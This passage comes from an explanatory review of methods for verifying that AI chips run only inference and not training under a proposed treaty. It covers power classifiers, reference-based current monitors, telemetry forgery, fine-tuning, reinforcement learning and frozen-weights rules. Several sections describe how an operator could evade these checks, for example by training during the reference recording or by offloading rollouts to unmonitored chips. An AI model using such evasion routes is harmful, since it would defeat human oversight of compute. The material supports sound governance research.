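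They also tried eight types of disguise, only one of which often worked. Its strongest version still escaped detection after a full day in 13% of simulated runs. But it made learning less efficient. In a small real training experiment, the disguised run needed 93% more computation to reach the same result. That would discourage most companies, though a state that badly wanted the model might accept it. The detector could also mistake other regular activity for training, including some kinds of large-scale inference. All the power data came from a model of a data centre. The researchers had to build the inference part of it themselves and have not checked that part against real measurements.

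### Measuring from outside the chip

An inspector can also put a sensor on an individual GPU. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a probe around the power cables of an H200 and measured the current 10 million times a second. Their classifier distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, even for AI models it had not seen. The weight update was especially easy to recognise. The researchers also tested four ways to disguise training, which slowed it by 28–69%. The classifier caught three of them at least 99% of the time without having seen examples of them. It caught the fourth 48–88% of the time, or at least 98% after the researchers added a rule to detect the weight update.

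These classifiers learn from examples of training, so their success depends on how well the examples match what the operator does. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) describes a method that needs no examples of training or of ways to disguise it. The operator declares what the chip will do, the verifier records the current while the chip does it, and software later raises an alarm whenever the current looks different from the recording.

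In the main test, on a single H200, Kimpson hid short periods of training among ordinary inference. The monitor detected all 188 of them, typically within three seconds of the start. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work, but the chip was idle for more than eight of those hours, including when the false alarm occurred. There were no false alarms during the roughly 28 minutes of live inference, but with so little data the true rate could be as high as six an hour.

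The method depends on a clean recording of the declared work, which Kimpson calls the reference. If inspectors leave out a type of work, the monitor raises constant alarms when the chip does that work, so they will notice the mistake. Other mistakes are harder to see. The monitor uses one set of recordings to learn what declared work looks like and another to set how unusual the current must be to trigger an alarm. When the second set contained idle time but the first did not, this threshold rose so high that the monitor missed all 188 episodes. It also raised no false alarms, so it appeared to be working properly.

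An operator could cause the same failure by training during the recording. Adding about 90 seconds of training to a 28-minute set was enough to hide the most difficult run completely. Inspectors could test the monitor by running some training themselves, but this monitor would have passed because it still caught more than 99% of ordinary training. They would have to make sure that the operator wasn't training while they recorded the reference, which is what the monitor is meant to detect. They could supervise the recording closely, but a commercial service may run many models, and they would need to record them all. They would also have to return on several days, because a monitor using a reference from one session flagged 29% of the same work on other days.

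An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be a harmless simulation. Still, the approach has an advantage over classifiers trained on data from other equipment. When Kimpson applied two of Gargiulo and Kulp's published classifiers to the new recordings, one labelled all the processing of users' prompts as training. The other mostly avoided this mistake but missed one of the hidden runs entirely. Kimpson's own monitor has so far been tested on only one small model, with 168 million parameters, and on disguises that were not adapted to defeat it.

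Outside sensors may also expose the operator's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp cite earlier work that used physical signals from chips to recover the structure and weights of AI models, and even users' text. Nine readings a second would probably reveal much less, and a meter on a whole building even less.

### Can the chip's own readings be trusted?

The operator may be able to edit telemetry, though not what an outside sensor records. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that even high-end GPUs such as the H100 have no trustworthy way to monitor their own use. Whoever controls the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Researchers have also repeatedly broken into the secure areas inside processors that might otherwise offer protection.

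For this reason Rahman and Tajdari make their results conditional on three hardware protections:

- The monitoring software must read the counters through a path that the operator cannot alter.
- The chip must sign its readings in a way that prevents the operator from substituting or replaying old ones.
- Secure boot must ensure that the operator has not replaced the monitoring software with a more lenient version.

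A cloud company can manage without some of these, but a verifier in a rival state's data centre would need all three. Kimpson and colleagues note that the protected reading path and the attested monitoring firmware do not yet exist.

Until they do, a verifier could compare telemetry with an independent meter. Rahman and Tajdari tried this on a desktop computer with an ordinary smart plug. For undisguised work, the power measured at the wall rose and fell with the GPU's own readings. Some of the disguises made the rest of the computer work much harder, which the plug detected but the GPU's telemetry did not.

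Monfared and colleagues suggest checks that don't rely on the counters. The verifier sends the chip a demanding calculation and times the answer, or tests whether certain data is in the chip's memory. A slow response suggests the chip is busy with something else. The researchers describe these measurements as rough indicators rather than proofs. The measurements show how heavily a chip is being used, but not whether it is training.

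### Nvidia's mining limiter

Manufacturers have already sold chips that recognise a particular use and restrict it. In February 2021 Nvidia released the GeForce RTX 3060, a graphics card that detected when its owner was mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum and cut the mining speed by about half. Nvidia wanted to keep its cards available to gamers while miners were buying them in bulk. The driver, the firmware and the chip checked one another to make the restriction harder to remove.

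Within weeks, Nvidia accidentally released a driver for developers that switched the limiter off. The company put a revised limiter on other cards that May, and miners gradually found ways around it. By May 2022 they could download software that restored nearly full speed on most of the restricted cards. The limiter lost its purpose that September, when Ethereum stopped using mining.

Nvidia's task was easier than detecting training, because it had to recognise one published algorithm, while training can take many forms. Miners who wanted to earn more from their own cards still defeated the limiter in about 15 months, with far fewer resources than a state has.

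## Do fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and distributed training defeat the distinction?

The methods described so far mostly assume a long training run on thousands of closely linked chips. Developers also improve models with techniques that need only a few chips, consist largely of inference, or spread the work over the internet. Critics argue that these techniques make the distinction between training and inference useless for regulation. Each technique could make the distinction harder to define, evade the detectors, or keep a run below the size at which a rule applies.

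### Fine-tuning and shrinking thresholds

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller dataset, usually to teach it a particular skill or style. It changes the weights, so it is training by definition, but it takes very little computation. Fine-tuning Llama 3-70B on 100 million tokens takes about 4.2 × 10^19 operations, 150,000 times fewer than Meta's original run. Sixteen H100s, the most the draft treaty would leave unmonitored, could do it in about two hours.

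A popular, cheaper form of fine-tuning leaves the original weights alone and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights that the chip uses with them. Adapters can be hundreds or thousands of times smaller than the model. A weight snapshot would consist almost entirely of the unchanged original and could pass for an approved model, unless inspectors also looked for the adapter. This kind of light fine-tuning was also the hardest disguise for Rahman and Tajdari's classifier to detect.

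Shavit accepted that his system, designed for large training runs, would miss small ones. That gap matters because, as *Beyond Training* finds, fine-tuning can remove safeguards built into a model, although controls on the platform that serves it can survive. When a company declares that it is fine-tuning a model for a customer, an auditor can check the work by repeating parts of it. *ReplayAudit* (2026) studies how to choose those parts, using sealed records of the model's error and of how much each step changed the weights. This method can expose a false account of declared fine-tuning but does not detect undeclared fine-tuning.

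The size threshold is also becoming less useful for large models. In December 2026 Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most Claude models released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. The repealed US executive order set its threshold at 10^26, so it would not have required Anthropic to report those runs.

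Governments could lower the threshold as training becomes more efficient, but this would give the verifier more work. In Shavit's example of 100,000 H100s, looking for runs of 10^23 operations instead of 10^24 would raise the number of inspections tenfold, to about 76,000 a year. Scher and colleagues' proposed treaty would therefore also prohibit research that advances towards superintelligence or makes the agreement harder to verify.

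### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning causes more trouble for the definition because a single run contains both activities. Developers use it to teach models to solve mathematical problems, write software and use tools. One cycle works as follows:

1. Chips running the current model generate several answers, called rollouts, to each of a batch of problems. The weights stay fixed during this step.
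2. A program or another model scores the rollouts, for instance by testing the code they contain.
3. The training software runs forward and backward passes over the rollouts and changes the weights to make high-scoring answers more likely.
4. The software copies the new weights to the chips that generate rollouts, and the cycle starts again.

Generating rollouts, the first step, takes most of the time. In 2025 researchers at Moonshot AI and Tsinghua University, who were developing a faster system called Seer, measured the cycle for three models and found that rollouts took between 63% and 87% of it. If the software trains once on every token it generates, rollouts make up only a quarter of the arithmetic, because generation takes 2 operations per parameter for each token and learning takes 6. That share rises if the developer throws many rollouts away. Rollouts take so long because chips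 that generate text spend much of their time waiting for memory.

If a chip only generates rollouts, a classifier that monitored it for 30 seconds would correctly report inference. But the chip's weights change with every cycle, and the cluster as a whole is training a model. The definition still works if the verifier applies it to the whole cluster over a period longer than one cycle. A rule with a size threshold must also state whether rollouts count, or an operator could leave a quarter or more of a run out of its total.

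Shavit wanted the operator to hash ordinary training data before the run. The operator can't do that with rollouts, because each batch depends on weights from the previous cycle. It could instead commit to the starting weights, the problems, the scoring program and the random numbers used to pick each token. If inference were exactly repeatable, these would determine the rollouts, and a verifier could regenerate a sample of them.

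*Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) shows that this kind of repetition is possible on Nvidia chips if the software avoids operations that add numbers in an unpredictable order. In reinforcement learning, the operator would also have to record which version of the weights produced each token, since some systems keep generating tokens while they update the weights. Even with those records, a model learning to use tools may consult websites or other software whose responses later change. The verifier couldn't regenerate the original responses, and a dishonest operator could make them up.

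In *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, Dean and Larsen (2026) propose classifying computation by its purpose. Each company would log all its workloads and state, for inference, whether the outputs feed into training. Rollouts count as internal inference, but those used to make models more capable go into the same "capabilities" total as training. In an example disclosure, 2% of a company's computation serves customers and also supplies material for training. They consider their basic method too weak to verify a slowdown, but argue that extra auditing could hold the error to about 6% even when companies try to cheat.

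This makes more sense than asking whether a rollout is training. But it depends on company records and outside auditors, because a chip can't detect what somebody will later do with its output. Lifland (2026) points out in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* that a company could also evade almost any such restriction by using chips that nobody effectively monitors. A government could plausibly demand these records from its own companies, but a rival state would have much more reason to falsify them.

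### Training without a backward pass

Some training methods use only forward passes. In evolution strategies, the software makes many slightly different versions of a model by adding random changes to its weights. It runs each version on a set of problems, scores the results, and moves the original weights towards the changes that scored well:

w_new = w + [α / (nσ)] × (F₁ε₁ + F₂ε₂ + … + Fₙεₙ)

- **w** is the current set of weights.
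- **n** is the number of versions tested.
- **ε₁ to εₙ** are the random changes, one for each version.
- **σ** sets how large those changes are.
- **F₁ to Fₙ** are the scores of the versions.
- **α** sets how far the weights move in one step.

*Evolution Strategies at Scale* (Qiu et al., 2025) used this method to fine-tune language models of up to 8 billion parameters, with only 30 versions of the model in each step. *Evolution Strategies at the Hyperscale* (Sarkar et al., 2025) simplified the random changes so that the method ran at up to 91% of the speed of ordinary inference.

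Many of the usual signs of training would disappear. The chips don't store gradients or running averages of them, and they don't keep activations for a backward pass, so memory use can look much like it does during inference. Chips that use the same random number generator can also recreate each other's changes, so they need to exchange only the scores. A detector that looks for backward passes or heavy traffic would probably miss such a run.

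Evolution strategies still change the weights, so Shavit's snapshots would contain weights that match no approved model, and the operator would have to explain them. Evolution strategies also suit small improvements to a trained model better than training a large one from scratch, because a score measures only how well a whole version of the model did, while a backward pass gives a separate correction for every weight.

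### Training over the internet

Distributed training mainly threatens rules that rely on finding one large cluster. *ImportAI 449* (2026) describes Covenant 72B, a model with 72 billion parameters that about 20 separate participants trained together on roughly 1.1 trillion tokens. Each used eight Nvidia B200 chips. The run took about 4.8 × 10^23 operations, nearly half the draft treaty's threshold for an outright ban. Eight B200s have about the same peak speed as 18 H100s, so each participant's hardware only slightly exceeded the treaty's limit for unmonitored chips.

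Instead of pooling gradients after every step, each participant trained its own copy of the model for 30 steps and then sent the others a summary of how its weights had changed, compressed to 1/146 of its full size. The developers report that the model performs about as well as conventionally trained models with similar computing budgets, but they did not train the same model conventionally for comparison. A frontier run would need thousands of such groups.

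Every participant in a run like this still does forward passes, backward passes and updates, so cloud companies hosting it could each recognise their share and add the shares together, as Seferis and Fist argued in 2025. This works less well for reinforcement learning, because one company could host only rollouts and correctly classify its share as inference. The startup Prime Intellect showed in 2025 that this division of labour is practical by training INTELLECT-2, a 32-billion-parameter model, with rollouts from volunteers' computers around the world.

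### Slower cables and simpler chips

Governments could try to make training impractical on inference clusters, so that nobody would need to detect it. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests replacing the fast cables between server racks, which carry about 400 gigabytes a second, with ones limited to about 100 megabytes. Taps could then limit the traffic further, for example to 100 kilobytes.

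Text needs very little bandwidth. In late 2025 Google had the equivalent of roughly 3 million H100s and processed 480 trillion tokens a month. A rack holds the equivalent of about 100 H100s, so if all of Google's chips had been serving text, each rack would have handled about 6,000 tokens a second. At 4 bytes per token, that is 24 kilobytes a second.

The table shows how long one rack would take to send its updates for a model the size of Covenant 72B.

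| Speed of the link | All gradients at 16 bits (144 GB) | Compressed update (2 GB) |
|---|---|---|
| 400 GB per second | 0.4 seconds | 0.005 seconds |
| 100 MB per second | 24 minutes | 20 seconds |
| 100 KB per second | 17 days | 5.5 hours |

Suppose the rack sends a compressed update after every 30 training steps, which take five minutes. Counting only the time to send the update, the 100-megabyte limit would slow training by about 7%, while the 100-kilobyte limit would make it 67 times slower. Only the 100-kilobyte limit would hinder training much, but it would also rule out most video services. Operators that move users' intermediate results between racks would have to redesign their systems.

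Even the stricter limit works only if training has to move a lot of data, but evolution strategies exchange only scores, and rollouts are ordinary text. Better compression could weaken the limit further.

Chips designed only for inference have a similar weakness. A manufacturer can leave out the fast connections and large memory that training normally needs, but a backward pass consists of matrix multiplications like those in a forward pass. A chip flexible enough to run many models could therefore probably train one slowly, and evolution strategies would need no backward pass. A more restrictive design builds the weights permanently into the silicon. The startup Taalas announced such a chip in early 2026, using an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. Nobody can retrain the built-in weights, and changing to a different model requires a new chip, but the chip does support adapters.

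### Allow only frozen weights

The best answer to most of these cases is to enforce the definition directly with a frozen-weights rule. The cluster may run only approved models, and the operator must be able to use those models' fixed weights to reproduce anything that leaves the cluster. The verifier then doesn't need to recognise every form of training.

*Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization* argues that inference naturally divides into many separate jobs, each with a small input, a small output and a limited amount of computation, and that frontier training can't be divided this way. A million-token request takes up about 2 megabytes, and anyone with the frozen model can reproduce the answer from it. A training run on a trillion tokens needs a million times as much data and even more computation. Splitting the run into small steps doesn't make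 the inputs small, because each step needs the current weights and optimizer state. For a model with a few trillion parameters, these take up 10 to 20 terabytes, or 5 to 10 million times the size of the request.

A related design, *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration*, has the operator show that a permitted computation predicts randomly chosen outputs well. The better the prediction, the less room there is to hide other results in the outputs. Checking samples need not take much compute. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification* estimates that tens to hundreds of ordinary processors, running continuously, would be enough for an operator of any size.

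The rule catches a fine-tuned model, an undeclared adapter and the altered versions that evolution strategies produce, because none of them is on the approved list. It also stops reinforcement learning from loading new weights after each cycle. But like the network taps, it checks only what leaves the cluster, so an operator could still train inside and smuggle out the results. *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* lists three safeguards and considers at least one of them necessary:

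- Tests of the chips' work or memory account for more than 95% of the cluster's computation.
- The verifier wipes the cluster's memory every few minutes.
- Recomputation reduces the capacity for hidden messages to less than 0.01%.

The same post reports no prototype that reaches any of these levels. Amodo Design's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes a pilot that combines network taps and recomputation on a rack of H200s, along with work on memory wipes. The firm's first attempt to wipe a rack took about 24 hours and left more than 100 terabytes untouched. Moving the storage drives out of the rack might cut the time to about 43 minutes, still far too slow for a wipe every few minutes.

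Rollouts are a harder test of the rule. Suppose an operator uses an approved model to generate millions of solutions to programming problems, then trains a different model on them at an unmonitored site. Every rollout comes from frozen weights and a small input, so the monitored cluster follows the rule. The unmonitored site doesn't have to generate the rollouts, which may be the most time-consuming part of reinforcement learning.

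The operator still has to train the hidden model on chips outside the monitored clusters. Training a 70-billion-parameter model on 10 billion tokens of rollouts would take sixteen H100s about a week, and a trillion tokens would take them two years. The rollouts would also become less useful as the hidden model improved, because the approved model would keep producing the same kind of answers, and replacing it with the improved model would break the frozen-weights rule. The rule therefore limits this strategy but can't prevent it, and the remaining protection comes from tracking chips outside the monitored clusters.

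### Should inference come first?

*AI 2040*, a scenario and policy plan by the AI Futures Project, recommends that the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040 while companies develop AI slowly and openly. According to Lui's *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (2026), the plan would start by verifying that monitored chips do only inference and later move on to verifying permitted training.

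The case for verifying inference first is partly practical. David (in Somerville) (2026), a self-described non-expert, argues in the summary *Recent work on AI workload verification* that a treaty to pause training today would probably mean shutting data centres down, because the tools for checking them are not ready. Verified inference would let governments turn them back on. A published discussion of Cankaya's design also favours starting with inference and relying on audits of finished models until training verification is ready.

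Lui thinks inference-only verification is worth developing, but she warns against putting most of the field's technical and political effort into it. She describes training verification as arguably more demanding but says it would let some training continue. The disagreement is therefore largely about what an agreement should allow. Inference-only verification suits a complete pause, but it would not be enough for the draft treaty, which permits some monitored training, or for the later stages of *AI 2040*. If researchers neglected training verification in the meantime, governments might find that a complete pause was the only agreement they could check.

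During a pause on training, operators could also use the permitted models to do AI research, and Cankaya expects that checking only the split between training and inference will not be enough. Amodo Design lists three claims that a verifier might want to check: that chips do only inference, that the model a company uses for its own research has passed certain tests, and that training follows agreed code and data. Some tools can help check several of these claims, others only one. Network taps and recomputation would remain useful if an agreement later allowed some training, but the operator would have to remove strict bandwidth limits from any cluster permitted to train.
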